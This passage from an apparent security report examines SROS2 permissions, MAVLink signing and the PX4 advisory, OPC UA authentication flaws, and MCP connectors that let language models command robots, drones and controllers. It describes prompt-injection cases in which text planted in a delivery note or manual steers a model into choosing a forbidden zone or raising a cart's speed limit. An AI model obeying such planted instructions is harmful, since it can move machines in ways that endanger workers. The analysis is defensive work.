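The extra work for engineers may be a bigger obstacle. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, adapted existing ROS 2 systems to SROS2 in 2022 and 2023 and found many of the usual tools difficult and unintuitive to use with security turned on. Different DDS products also cannot communicate securely with each other, according to the ROS 2 documentation. Fazzari's 2019 design used security features that every compliant product must support, partly so that different vendors' products would work together.

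Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in SROS2, their own set of tools. It had no dedicated utility for delivering the files to robots and gave little help with renewing keys and certificates. It also made authentication and encryption hard to configure separately, so an engineer could not easily authenticate commands without the overhead of encryption. They also cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73% of participants said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% said their organisations had invested at all. The developers blame this partly on tools that are hard to use, although the survey figures do not show the cause.

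### A permitted topic and an unwise value

SROS2 can limit which commands a language model can send to a robot. An engineer can put the connector that passes on the model's commands in its own enclave and allow it to send navigation goals but not speed commands. If the restriction holds, the model has to go through Nav2 and cannot drive the wheels directly.

The permission file cannot restrict the content of a goal. It cannot allow zone A and forbid zone B when both goals use the same action. It also cannot distinguish a planner's command to creep forward from a command to drive at full speed towards a worker, so other software, such as the wheel controller, has to impose any speed limit. If a sentence hidden in a delivery note causes the model to choose zone B, SROS2 will still deliver that goal.

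## MAVLink signing and the 2026 PX4 advisory

The only built-in protection in MAVLink, the drone protocol, is message signing, which is optional and usually relies on one secret key that every trusted device shares. MAVLink has nothing as detailed as SROS2, which can give each program on a robot its own credentials and list of permitted topics. In March 2026 a US government agency published a security advisory about PX4, one of the two main open-source autopilots, because it accepts commands from anyone who can reach it until somebody turns signing on.

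An autopilot is the software that keeps a drone stable and flies it along a route. Operators usually work with it through a ground control station, a program on a laptop or tablet. According to *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a study of logic flaws in drone software, PX4 and its main rival ArduPilot both offer MAVLink as an interface for operators, so the same ground station can work with either. Operators use MAVLink to upload missions, adjust flight settings, set the home position and draw geofences, the boundaries a drone should stay within. Anyone who can send MAVLink messages may therefore be able to change the drone's limits as well as its route.

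MAVLink 1 had no authentication. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that anyone able to transmit on the right frequency could send commands to a drone that used it. The paper also gives typical speeds of 19.2 to 250 kilobits a second for the radios that carry MAVLink. Every extra byte matters at those speeds, which helps explain why the signature in MAVLink 2 is so short.

### How the signature works

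MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes a secret key of 32 bytes, or 256 bits, that both ends of a connection store. To sign a message, the sender puts the key, the message and a few other values one after another and runs them through SHA-256. This is a hash function, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random and change completely if the input changes at all. The sender keeps only the first 48 bits:

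signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256 (key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

The receiver has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If someone altered the message in transit or wrote it without the key, the results will almost certainly differ and the receiver discards the message. Signing adds 13 bytes to a message, with 6 for the signature, 6 for the timestamp and 1 for the link ID. On a 19.2-kilobit-per-second radio, the extra bytes take about 5 milliseconds to send.

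*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* calls this method HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of combining a key with a hash, but MAVLink uses a plain hash with the key placed before the message. A known weakness of such hashes is that someone who sees the complete hash of one message can compute a valid hash for a longer message without knowing the key. MAVLink avoids this by sending only 48 of the hash's 256 bits.

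The timestamp guards against replayed messages. It counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015, and the sender must increase it with every message. The receiver stores the last timestamp it accepted from each source and rejects any message with an older one, even if the signature is genuine. If the receiver has no earlier timestamp from a source, it accepts only messages that are at most one minute old.

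Signing requires a roughly correct time, which a drone may not have when it starts up. MAVLink recommends saving the current timestamp at least once a minute and correcting it when the drone gets a GPS fix. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves the timestamp only when somebody sets a key or when it shuts down properly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved timestamp is therefore usually as old as the key.

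The link ID lets a receiver check timestamps separately on each connection. If a ground station uses both Wi-Fi and a slower radio, a message sent by radio may arrive after a newer one sent over Wi-Fi. With a single timestamp check across both links, the drone would reject the late message as a replay.

### The odds of guessing a signature

Someone who doesn't have the key and guesses a 48-bit signature at random has a one in 2⁴⁸ chance, or about one in 281 trillion, with each message. A signed message takes up at least 25 bytes, so a 250-kilobit-per-second radio can carry at most 1,250 guesses a second. At that rate, 281 trillion guesses would take about 7,100 years. A much faster network connection carrying 100,000 guesses a second would still take about 89 years, and the drone would have to stay switched on the whole time. Sending the full hash would add 26 bytes to every message, with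 little practical benefit to a drone in flight.

The key may be easier to guess than the signature. No computer could guess a random 256-bit key, but MAVLink also lets operators make a key from a passphrase. Such a key is only as strong as the passphrase, and an attacker can test guesses against a recorded message without contacting the drone. MAVLink advises developers to remove signatures from log files so that attackers cannot easily collect them.

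Signing does not encrypt, so anyone with a suitable receiver can still read the drone's position, its mission and the operator's commands.

### Messages that need no signature

MAVLink lets each developer decide which unsigned messages to accept. The documentation suggests, for example, accepting all messages over a USB cable, or accepting unsigned messages until the first signed one arrives. It also says developers should be able to let a program accept messages with a wrong signature, with a prominent warning, so that the operator of a lost drone with a damaged key can still see its position. The system must reject unsigned messages that fall outside the developer's chosen exceptions, since signing would otherwise have no benefit.

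PX4 accepts two types of unsigned message on every link: heartbeats, which tell other devices that a system is present, and reports on the state of the radio. It also accepts unsigned reports of nearby aircraft, because the receivers that produce them generally cannot sign messages. PX4 used to accept these aircraft reports on every link, so anyone on the network could have reported a nonexistent aircraft for the drone to avoid. The current version accepts them only on a link the operator has set aside for a traffic receiver.

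### What the advisory covers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its advisory on PX4 on 31 March 2026, after Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation reported the vulnerability, now numbered CVE-2026-1579. Its entry in the public CVE catalogue, *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), states that MAVLink does not require cryptographic authentication by default. Without signing, anyone with access to a drone's MAVLink connection can send it any message, including one that gives access to the autopilot's command line.

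The entry lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard scoring system, and 9.3 under version 4.0. The score is high because an attacker could act over a network, without an account or help from a user, and could seriously affect the whole system. It is calculated on the assumption that the attacker can already reach the MAVLink connection, so it doesn't measure how many drones are exposed. A drone behind a well-configured VPN gets the same 9.8 as one with an open radio link.

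CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as the affected sectors. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the problem. It advises owners to keep control systems off the internet and behind firewalls, and to use VPNs for remote access. In the advisory, PX4 recommends turning on signing for every connection except USB.

Both documents list only one affected version, v1.16.0 SITL, which runs the autopilot in a simulator. The problem they describe is much broader. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, written for v1.17, confirms that all MAVLink messages are unauthenticated by default and does not limit this to simulators.

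### How late signing came to PX4

Users had asked for signing long before the advisory. In the forum thread *Message Signing In PX4*, a user, John, noted that nobody had merged the proposed code into PX4, although one proposal had been open since 2021. A matching proposal for QGroundControl, a popular ground station program, had been abandoned by its author. Another user, Dagar, suggested encrypting the connection instead. Quad Lab's *MAVLINK 2 메시지 서명*, a Korean guide, also reports that PX4 did not officially support signing and that its developers preferred encryption.

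It is unclear exactly when this changed. PX4's v1.17 release notes don't list signing among the MAVLink changes, but the v1.18 notes include instructions for people who "used signing in v1.17". The agenda of a PX4 (2026) developer call shows that in May 2026 v1.17 was the latest stable release and v1.18 was still an early test version. Operators using the version named in the advisory therefore probably had to upgrade before they could follow its main recommendation. Until then, they could protect the connection another way.

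Version 1.18, now the stable release, makes PX4's signing conform to the MAVLink standard, so it should work with any ground station that supports signing. Signing is on whenever the drone's memory card holds a valid key, and it then applies to every connection, including USB. Nobody can change the key while the drone is armed, meaning its motors are enabled.

The new version also accepts a key over any connection. An earlier design accepted one only over USB, so a person had to be next to the drone to set it. Changing an existing key requires a message signed with the old one, but the first key can be set without a signature. PX4 therefore warns owners to set the first key before the drone uses an untrusted link. If a stranger sets it first, the owner's ground station is locked out until somebody removes the key from the memory card.

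### A flaw or a documented default

Cyviation and PX4 agree on the facts but describe them differently. CYVIATION (2026), in its announcement of 7 April, called the missing check "a major security flaw" that required immediate action and said its researchers had discovered it. The company warned that a hacker on the drone's network could bypass the operator and take control. DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* took the same view in the trade press, but said readers could fix the problem by changing their configuration.

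PX4's hardening guide describes the open default as "intentional for development and testing". PX4's developers hold the companies that build the software into drones responsible for securing the finished product. Those companies might use an encrypted radio, a VPN or signing, and the developers cannot know which. A default key would not help either, because it would be the same in every copy of the software and anyone could download it.

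Cyviation's claim to have discovered the problem is weak, because MAVLink's documentation already described signing as something developers had to add, and *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* had described the lack of authentication in February. But a documented default can still be dangerous, because, as with ROS 2, a manufacturer that forgets to turn security on will not notice in a test. PX4's case was also weaker in March than it is now, because PX4 was relying on manufacturers to turn on a feature that had only just become available.

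The advisory gives manufacturers and their customers a reference number to look up and a reason to ask whether a drone uses signing. The similar default in ROS 2 has no such number. PX4 could go further without choosing keys for owners. For example, it could prevent a drone from arming until the owner sets a key or confirms that the link is protected another way. This would inconvenience developers who often test drones in simulators, but they would only have to turn the check off once.

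### ArduPilot's defaults

ArduPilot had signing before PX4, as a user complains in the forum thread *Mavlink Signing Support for PX4*. ArduPilot also leaves signing off until the operator creates a key, and the CVE entry's description of MAVLink's defaults applies to it too, although the entry lists only PX4 as affected. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* explains how to create a key in Mission Planner, a ground station program, and load it onto the autopilot.

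| | PX4 v1.18 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Commands before anyone sets a key | Accepted unsigned | Accepted unsigned |
| Commands over USB afterwards | Need a signature | Need no signature |
| Status data from the drone | Signed but readable | Readable, and still sent to ground stations without the key |
| Recovery from a lost key | Delete the key from the memory card, or reinstall the software through a debug port | Connect by USB and set a new key |

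ArduPilot's approach is more convenient for an owner who loses a key, but it also lets anyone with a cable replace the key. Replacing the key on PX4 requires access to the memory card or the circuit board, which may not be much harder on a drone with an exposed card slot.

On ArduPilot, signing also protects only ports that use MAVLink 2. If the operator leaves one port on the older protocol, that port will still accept commands without a key. PX4 has used MAVLink 2 by default since v1.17.

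### Encrypting the connection instead

PX4's guide presents encryption below MAVLink as a full alternative to signing. A VPN or an encrypted radio can hide messages as well as authenticate them, and can use cryptography that many experts have examined. PX4 acknowledges that nobody has audited its own signing code, although the protocol was audited when it was drafted.

Encryption protects a command only until it is decrypted. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested drones that received commands over a 5G mobile network. 5G encrypts the radio signal, but the base station decrypts it before passing it on. In one experiment, the researchers controlled the base station and altered a command after decryption. The drone carried out the altered command while the ground station showed an apparently normal session. An attacker would first have to take over a base station, and the researchers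 do not claim that every commercial network would fail this way. A signature would have exposed the change because the base station doesn't have the key, and so would a VPN running all the way from the ground station to the drone.

Encrypted radios can have the same problem with keys as signing. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* reports that the widely used SiK radios offer encryption, but all radios in a network share one fixed key.

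### Storing and sharing the key

The ground station usually creates the key, and MAVLink advises operators to copy it to each device over a secure connection such as a USB cable. Devices must never pass the key on to others automatically, since the next connection might be an open radio link. PX4 stores the key in an ordinary file on the memory card, where anyone who picks up the drone can read it.

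One stolen drone can therefore compromise a fleet that shares one key. The owner then has to put a new key on every other drone, ground station and onboard computer, because PX4 cannot change keys automatically. A drone in flight cannot receive the new key until it has landed and disarmed.

A secure element, a chip that stores keys, could protect the signing key better, and support for one made by NXP was on the agenda of PX4's developer call in May 2026. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) proposes a more thorough change. Each drone would have its own key pair, and hardware would seal the private key, using either a secure element or a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a fingerprint. An attacker could then not impersonate the drone just by reading its memory. The drone and the ground station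 would also agree on a new key for each session, and the ground station could announce that a lost drone was no longer trusted.

Public-key signatures could identify the sender of each message, but they are much longer than MAVLink's current 6-byte signatures. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a developer discusses a 4,627-byte signature designed to withstand future quantum computers. It is about 770 times as long as the current one and would take 0.15 seconds to send on a 250-kilobit radio and almost two seconds on the slowest radios. Another participant objected that signatures should be as short as practical, preferably not much longer than they are now. Using public keys only to set up a session, and short signatures afterwards, avoids most of this overhead.

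Many operators do not use even the simple shared key. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) attributes the limited uptake of MAVLink signing to hardware and performance constraints. It adds that key management is hard to fit into existing systems, whose designers put low overhead ahead of security. According to MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, developers must also write code in each program to store the key and decide which unsigned messages to accept, because the software libraries do not handle these tasks.

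Mixed equipment makes it difficult to adopt signing gradually. A device that does not support signing must discard signed messages, so an old camera may stop responding when the owner turns signing on. PX4 also does not forward unsigned messages between devices. The owner has to replace or update the camera, or leave signing off for the whole drone.

### One key for every sender

A drone that counts stock in a warehouse might carry a camera and a companion computer, and receive commands from a ground station. With PX4's signing, all of these devices share one key with the autopilot, so any of them can sign a message under another device's sender number. According to PX4's documentation, a signature shows that the sender holds the key, "not which device sent it".

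SROS2 can stop a hijacked camera program from commanding a robot's wheels, but an attacker who took over this drone's camera could sign a flight command as if it came from the ground station. In a log, the forged command would look the same as a real one. If the developer had followed MAVLink's advice to remove signatures from logs, the log would not even show whether the command was signed.

MAVLink allows a developer to give each connection its own key, so that the autopilot could identify which connection a command came from, although MAVLink's standard libraries support only one key per link. Signing would still not define what each device may do. Unless the developer added separate rules, the camera's key would work as well as the pilot's for uploading a mission.

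Stronger authentication does not solve this either. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) discusses SMACCMPilot, an autopilot from a US military research programme. The autopilot ensured that every command was authenticated and correctly formed, but it was still vulnerable to any correctly formed command that the protocol allowed and that could harm the drone.

Harm can occur without an attacker. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes an ArduPilot drone that switched to an old flight plan mid-mission. Parts of an earlier, failed upload had stayed in its memory, and the drone had accepted the new mission with items missing. Signing could have confirmed that every part came from a key holder, but not that the parts belonged to the same plan.

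A companion computer that runs a connector for a language model also needs the shared key. The autopilot will then accept a new mission from the model just as it would from the pilot, even if the owner meant the model only to operate the camera.

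## Authentication flaws in OPC UA

OPC UA, a protocol used in factories, has protections that MAVLink lacks. Each program can have its own certificate, people log in separately from the programs they use, and a server can control who reads or changes each value on a controller. But in 2025 a security researcher reported two ways around the certificate check, and a mathematical analysis of the standard found eight weaknesses. A more common problem, according to surveys of installed systems, is that many owners run OPC UA with its protections turned off or misconfigured.

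### From a certificate to a speed limit

Suppose a maintenance engineer wants to raise the speed limit of a transport cart. The limit is a value in the catalogue offered by the cart's controller, which is the server. The engineer's terminal is the client. In a well-protected system, the client, the server and the engineer must all identify themselves before the limit can change.

As in SROS2, each program has a private key, a certificate, and a trust list of certificates that an administrator has approved. TXOne Networks explains that when the terminal connects, the controller looks for the terminal's certificate on its list, and the terminal checks the controller's certificate in the same way. Without the second check, an attacker could pose as the controller and collect the engineer's password. The controller quarantines any certificate it has not seen before until someone approves it.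 Erba points out in *Resting on Feet of Clay* (2021) that this step assumes staff trained to know which certificates to trust.

The two programs then open a secure channel. They sign their opening messages with their private keys and agree on temporary keys, which protect everything they send afterwards (Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer, *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA*, 2025). The programs renew these temporary keys at intervals ranging from a few minutes to more than 40 days, depending on the server's settings.

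The terminal opens a session inside the channel, and the engineer logs in with a password or a personal certificate, which may be on a smart card. The server can also allow anonymous users. Because factories put reliability first, one operator can hand an open session to the next at a shift change, and the client can move its session to a new channel if a connection fails.

Finally, the server checks what the engineer may do. It grants permissions to roles. Wavestone's *A look at OPC-UA, an emerging modern ICS protocol* shows how these permissions apply to a single catalogue entry. For example, the operator role might allow someone to read the speed limit, while only the maintenance role allows them to change it. SROS2 is less precise because it controls access to whole topics. The server applies the same check to every client, including one that passes on a language model's commands.

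### Security modes, policies and "None"

A server offers clients a list of ways to connect. Each entry combines a security mode, which sets how much protection messages get, with a security policy, which names the cryptographic methods.

OPC UA has three security modes. "SignAndEncrypt" protects messages against changes and hides their contents. "Sign" only protects them against changes, so a separate monitoring system can still read the traffic. "None" does neither, and the programs do not prove their identities when they open the channel. According to Diemunsch and colleagues, "None" exists for scanning a network and finding faults. Course notes from the university LMU (2026) advise against ever using it in production but report that many sites use it there for convenience.

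A server in "None" mode can still require a user's password, so the mode does not always mean open access. A server can also use encryption without verifying who is connecting. Under the No Application Authentication setting, the server accepts every certificate and uses certificates only to protect the messages, so the trust list has no effect.

Security policies go out of date as researchers find weaknesses in the cryptographic methods they specify. The Basic128Rsa15 policy, for example, relies on an old form of RSA encryption. The standard now lists this policy as deprecated, meaning new systems should not use it, but some products still offer it so that older clients can connect.

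### Two ways around the certificate check

Companies usually add a VPN when industrial traffic crosses the internet. According to *No VPN Needed?* (2025) by Tom Tervoort, a specialist at the Dutch security company Secura, they often leave it out with OPC UA because the protocol has its own authentication and encryption. Tervoort examined whether this confidence was justified. FlowFuse's *OPC UA Protocol Security* (2026) quotes him as saying that OPC UA interested him because its designers had written their own cryptographic protocol instead of using an established one such as TLS.

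Tervoort presented two protocol flaws at security conferences in August 2025. Either can let an attacker's program pass as a trusted client without the private key of a trusted certificate. The conditions and scores below come from CISA's March 2025 advisory, *Siemens OPC UA*.

| | CVE-2024-42512 | CVE-2024-42513 |
|---|---|---|
| Class of flaw | Padding oracle | Relay attack |
| Condition on the server | The deprecated Basic128Rsa15 policy is on | An HTTPS endpoint is on |
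| Severity under CVSS 3.1 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Severity under CVSS 4.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Fixed version of the OPC Foundation's .NET library | 1.5.374.158 | 1.5.374.158 |

A padding oracle is a server that unintentionally reveals whether a message it decrypted had the correct form, for example by taking slightly longer to respond. An attacker who collects enough hints can do things that should require the server's private key. Daniel Bleichenbacher published the original attack on this form of RSA in 1998, before OPC UA existed.

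In a relay attack, the attacker forwards a legitimate program's proof of identity, and the recipient accepts it as the attacker's own. Conference Intel's *No VPN Needed?*, a summary of the talk, classifies Tervoort's other flaw as a relay attack. The flaw affects connections over HTTPS, the protocol that secures websites. OPC UA offers HTTPS as an alternative to its own secure channel.

OPC UA checks the program and the user separately, and both flaws bypass the check on the program. If a server allows anonymous users, the program's certificate may be the only thing it checks, so an attacker who bypasses that check can reach whatever anonymous users can. Requiring a password adds a second check, but the padding oracle may weaken that too. CERT@VDE's *CODESYS Control V3* (2025), an advisory about widely used controller software, warns that the flaw can also expose authentication information.

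CODESYS, which makes that software, disagrees with the official score for the padding oracle. The score is based on the attack being difficult, but CODESYS considers it fairly easy. Conference Intel reports that the attack took 15 minutes, which supports CODESYS's view.

### Which products had the flaws

Published counts of affected products differ. Tervoort gives no number in his abstract, which refers to "various implementations and configurations". FlowFuse reports that he spoke of at least seven affected products. Conference Intel reports that five of seven tested implementations were vulnerable, all in their default configurations, and lists CODESYS among the products.

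The claim about default configurations conflicts with CODESYS's advisory. CODESYS software has no HTTPS endpoints, and Basic128Rsa15 is off unless a device manufacturer enabled it when building the software into a product. Tervoort may have tested such a device, but the figure of five is doubtful without an explanation.

The two counts may also measure different things, since one software library can be part of many products. CISA's advisory alone covers eight Siemens product lines. The vendors' advisories are not enough to establish a firm total, but they show that the flaws affected the OPC Foundation's .NET library and those Siemens products, and that the padding oracle also affected CODESYS devices with the non-default setting.

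The OPC Foundation fixed both flaws in its .NET library, but plants had to wait for each manufacturer to update its products. In March 2025, Siemens offered updates for BRAUMAT, SISTAR, newer versions of Energy Manager PRO, and the plant supervision software WinCC V8.0 and WinCC Unified V19. It had no fix yet for WinCC Unified V18 or the simulation software SIMIT, and planned none for Industrial Edge for Machine Tools or IPC DiagMonitor. CISA no longer updates its advisories on Siemens products after the first version, so owners have to check Siemens's own advisories for later fixes.

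The HTTPS endpoint is off by default in WinCC Unified and IPC DiagMonitor, so customers who never turned it on were not exposed to the relay attack. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting either flaw when it published the advisory.

CODESYS released an update that adds documentation strongly discouraging manufacturers from turning on the old policy, but changes no functions. Manufacturers that have already turned it on must change the setting themselves and rebuild their software.

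### Testing the standard with a proof tool

While Tervoort tested products that implement OPC UA, Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer examined the standard itself. Diemunsch works for ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, and all three belong to the LORIA laboratory in Lorraine. They built a mathematical model of the standard's rules for channels, sessions and logins, which they collected from 528 pages in five documents.

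They then analysed the model with ProVerif, a program that tries to prove that a protocol is secure. The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, block, change or send any message. In some versions of the model, the attacker has also stolen keys. For each security guarantee, ProVerif either proves that no attack in the model breaks it, finds an attack that does, or reaches no answer.

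OPC UA's many options made the analysis difficult. A server can allow any combination of the three security modes as long as it allows at least one, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities. The three kinds of user login the team studied (password, certificate and anonymous) give another 7. Two families of cryptography give 3, as do the two ways of treating certificates. The team also considered four assumptions about stolen keys, and turned key renewal and moving sessions between channels on or off:

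7 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 7,056 configurations

A proof for a complex configuration also covers the simpler ones it contains, so the researchers did not have to prove each one separately. But ProVerif could not reach an answer for some of the most complex configurations.

The team tested five guarantees. Three concern the secrecy of users' passwords and of the data in requests and responses, with the data's secrecy tested separately for the client and the server. The other two concern authentication. When a server accepts a request, the named user must have sent it from the named client, and the server must not accept the same request twice. The client needs the same assurance about responses.

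In version 1.05.03 of the standard, the only security property that held in full was the secrecy of data from the server's point of view. The researchers found eight weaknesses, six of which also affect version 1.04, released in 2018. The table lists two closely related weaknesses in a single row.

| Weakness | What an attacker needs besides network access | Possible result | Response from the OPC Foundation |
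|---|---|---|---|
| A request arrives while one user is handing a session to another | Nothing | The server attributes it to the wrong user | New rules for handovers |
| The newer key exchange does not name the recipient | A stolen client key, and a server that accepts any certificate | The server attributes a request to the wrong client | The exchange must name the recipient |
| A user's signature does not cover the client | Stolen client and server keys | Impersonation of a user | Postponed; stronger logins planned |
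| A session does not prove its owner after a channel is renewed or replaced (two weaknesses) | A stolen client key and the "Sign" mode | Impersonation of a user | "Sign" off by default |
| Renewed channel keys have no link to the old ones | A stolen server key and some access to a client | Impersonation of a user | A link between the keys under consideration |
| Passwords may have no encryption of their own | Leaked channel keys | Exposure of a password | A recommendation to always encrypt passwords |
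| A server may sign data that it has not checked | A server that accepts any certificate | Impersonation of the server | Stricter checks before signing |

Most of these weaknesses arise because OPC UA checks the client, the channel, the session and the user in separate steps, and the standard did not always tie the result of one step to the next. Every check could succeed even though the server attributed a command to the wrong sender.

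The handover weakness lets this happen without stolen keys. For example, an operator asks the transport cart's controller to raise the speed limit, which only maintenance engineers may do. The request is delayed on the network, and the operator hands the session to an engineer before it arrives. The server could then treat the request as the engineer's and raise the limit.

Under the new rules, a client should open a separate session when someone needs higher permissions. The server must also finish older requests with the permissions of the user logged in before the handover. This prevents the operator from gaining the engineer's permissions, but the server can still attribute a request to the wrong person. Giving each new user a fresh session token would have fixed the attribution problem too, but it would have broken compatibility with existing products.

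Only the newer of the two cryptographic families, which uses elliptic curves, failed to name the recipient. Engineers expected it to be more secure, partly because it offers forward secrecy, which means a stolen key does not help anyone decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The older RSA exchange named the recipient because its encryption required it, and the standard lost that protection when its designers replaced the encryption. In the most serious example Diemunsch and colleagues give, a production server could carry out a command meant for a training server.

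### The repairs and what they left open

The OPC Foundation acknowledged all eight weaknesses and put most of its responses into the release candidate for version 1.05.04, a near-final draft of the standard. With these changes, the researchers proved all three secrecy guarantees, though not for every combination of options. The authentication guarantees still failed as originally stated. The researchers could prove only weaker versions, which exclude the risks the foundation had accepted, and again only for some combinations.

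One disagreement was about the theft of a server's long-term key. The foundation considered this a very strong assumption and would not break compatibility with installed products to protect against it. Anyone who steals the key can already impersonate the server, but the researchers found that the thief could also impersonate an honest user to the real server, even if the user logs in with a smart card. They point out that TLS 1.3 explicitly aims to prevent such attacks and that OPC UA's own threat model includes stolen keys.

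The researchers have the better argument on the standard's own terms. From a plant owner's point of view, though, the foundation can more easily justify postponing this repair than it could justify delaying a fix for Tervoort's flaws, because his attacks do not require a stolen key.

A ProVerif proof is also limited because the tool assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that an encrypted message reveals nothing to anyone without the key. Padding oracles break this assumption. The model leaves out HTTPS connections too, and because of these two limits the analysis could not have found either of Tervoort's flaws.

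The researchers did not request CVE numbers because the weaknesses are in a specification rather than a particular product. Owners who search for a controller's known vulnerabilities will therefore not find these weaknesses. Fixes to the standard also take a long time to reach factories, where every software update may require costly new approval tests.

### Servers that ask for no proof

Before 2025, most published research treated OPC UA's design as sound and looked for problems in how companies used it. In 2017, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published an analysis that found no systematic errors in the specification. The new work largely agrees with the BSI for cases in which no keys have leaked. However, Kaspersky Labs did find programming errors in 2017, reporting 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the OPC Foundation's own code.

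*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns et al., 2020) found problematic settings on 92% of the internet-reachable OPC UA servers it examined. Access control was missing on 24%, security was disabled on 24%, and 25% used deprecated cryptography. Some devices also shared certificates, so anyone who extracted the private key from one could impersonate the others.

A newer survey gives no evidence that security has improved. Bitsight's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* found that about 52% of internet-facing OPC UA devices in 2025 allowed access without authentication. About 80% sent data without encryption or protection against changes, and nearly 90% supported at least one deprecated policy. Basic128Rsa15 is only one of the deprecated policies, so the last figure does not show how many devices had Tervoort's padding oracle.

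The surveys may define missing access control differently, so the increase from 24% to 52% does not prove that owners have become more careless. Both also cover only devices reachable from the internet, not servers behind a firewall, and companies that expose a controller this way may be less careful than others.

Vendors share the blame with owners for insecure settings. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (Erba et al., 2021) examined 48 products and software libraries and found security problems in 38. Seven did not support OPC UA's security features at all. The other 31 supported some of them but relied on incomplete libraries and came with misleading instructions, so an engineer could follow the manual and still end up with an insecure server.

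Erba and colleagues also showed that these flaws let an attacker on the network steal users' passwords, read data about the industrial process and change the values that sensors and actuators exchanged. An earlier study had concluded that nobody could recover passwords from OPC UA, even in "None" mode.

These attacks exploit failures the standard was meant to prevent, such as a client not checking the server's certificate. Developers sometimes turn this check off for testing, and it may stay off in the finished system. Diemunsch and colleagues stress that the flaws they found can affect even a correctly configured system. This is true of the handover problem, but several of the others require a setting the owner can avoid, such as accepting every certificate.

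The 2025 discoveries hardly matter for a server that accepts anonymous users in "None" mode, because an attacker who can reach it already has the access it gives anonymous users. The owner can fix this without waiting for a new version of the standard, provided the product supports the security features. Even then, the owner depends on the OPC Foundation and the manufacturer to repair flaws in the design.

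Tervoort's padding oracle exploits a design flaw in a method that the standard once approved, but an owner can remove the weakness by turning off the Basic128Rsa15 security policy. CERT@VDE warns that clients that support only that policy will then fail to connect. A plant with an old operator terminal may therefore have to replace the terminal before it can secure the controller.

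## Software that connects language models to machines

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open an OPC UA session or publish on a ROS topic. A connector does this for the model, usually with credentials from the machine's owner. The controller can check those credentials but not what led the model to request a command.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to call other software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Ramos-Silva and Burke (2026) explain in *A Universal Large Language Model* that developers previously had to write the link between each model and each set of functions by hand. With MCP, one connector can serve ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

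### From a question to a new speed limit

Suppose a maintenance engineer has a chat program with a connector to the transport cart's OPC UA controller. The connector first gives the chat program a list of functions, with the name of each, a description in ordinary language and the values it needs. The chat program adds this list to the model's prompt.

The engineer asks why the cart is slow and attaches the supplier's manual. The model responds with a structured call to the "write value" function, giving the catalogue entry for the speed limit and the new value, 2. The chat program may ask the engineer to approve the call. The connector then logs in to the controller with its own certificate and account, writes the new limit and reports success to the model.

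All the controller's checks succeed because the connector's certificate is on the trust list, its account has the maintenance role, and nobody altered the message on the way. The speed limit rises from 1 to 2 metres a second, and the log shows that the connector's account made the change.

The call contains a function and its values, but not the source of those values. The log entry would therefore be the same whether the engineer had asked for a limit of 2, the model had misread the manual, or someone had planted a sentence in the manual telling AI systems to raise the limit.

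A more carefully designed connector could log in with the engineer's account instead of its own. The controller could then reject any change the engineer is not authorized to make, and the log would record the engineer's name. But if the planted sentence caused the change, the log would wrongly show the engineer as its source.

ROS and MAVLink give the machine even less information about who sent a command. A popular ROS connector sends its commands through rosbridge, the web gateway, so rosbridge appears as the sender to the robot's other nodes. On a drone with MAVLink signing, the connector normally shares one key with the pilot's ground station.

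### What the ROS connectors allow

*ROS MCP Server*, whose version 3.1.2 came out in September 2026, works with both versions of ROS. It lets a model publish and subscribe to topics, start actions, change nodes' settings and call services, which are single requests that a node answers. It also helps the model find out which topics and services a robot has, including the manufacturer's own. In one of the project's demonstrations, Claude had only the technicians' manuals for an industrial robot, but it worked out how to command the gripper, ran its own tests and reported the cause of a fault.

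This helps with diagnosis, but it also lets the model try to use anything rosbridge can reach. If rosbridge can publish speed commands, the model can move the robot without going through Nav2.

An October 2025 copy of the project's description, *ros mcp server*, listed permission controls as a planned feature. The current description still includes permissions among the contributions its developers would welcome. That list may be out of date, since it also includes support for actions, which the connector now has, but permissions are not listed among the current features either. For now, an owner who wants limits has to set them elsewhere, for example in rosbridge or with an SROS2 enclave.

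Other developers have built limits into the connector itself. *Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, which its developer announced on the ROS forum in June 2026, can cap speeds, block chosen topics and do dry runs, in which the robot does not carry out the commands.

### Drone connectors that start with flight turned off

Several MAVLink connectors do not let a model fly a drone until the owner changes a setting. In one of them, *mavlink-mcp* by the GitHub user deepak61296, the model can at first only read data and take pictures. The owner must turn on the flight functions, and must turn on a second switch to use them on a real drone. The connector treats a drone as real unless it receives a message that only ArduPilot's simulator sends.

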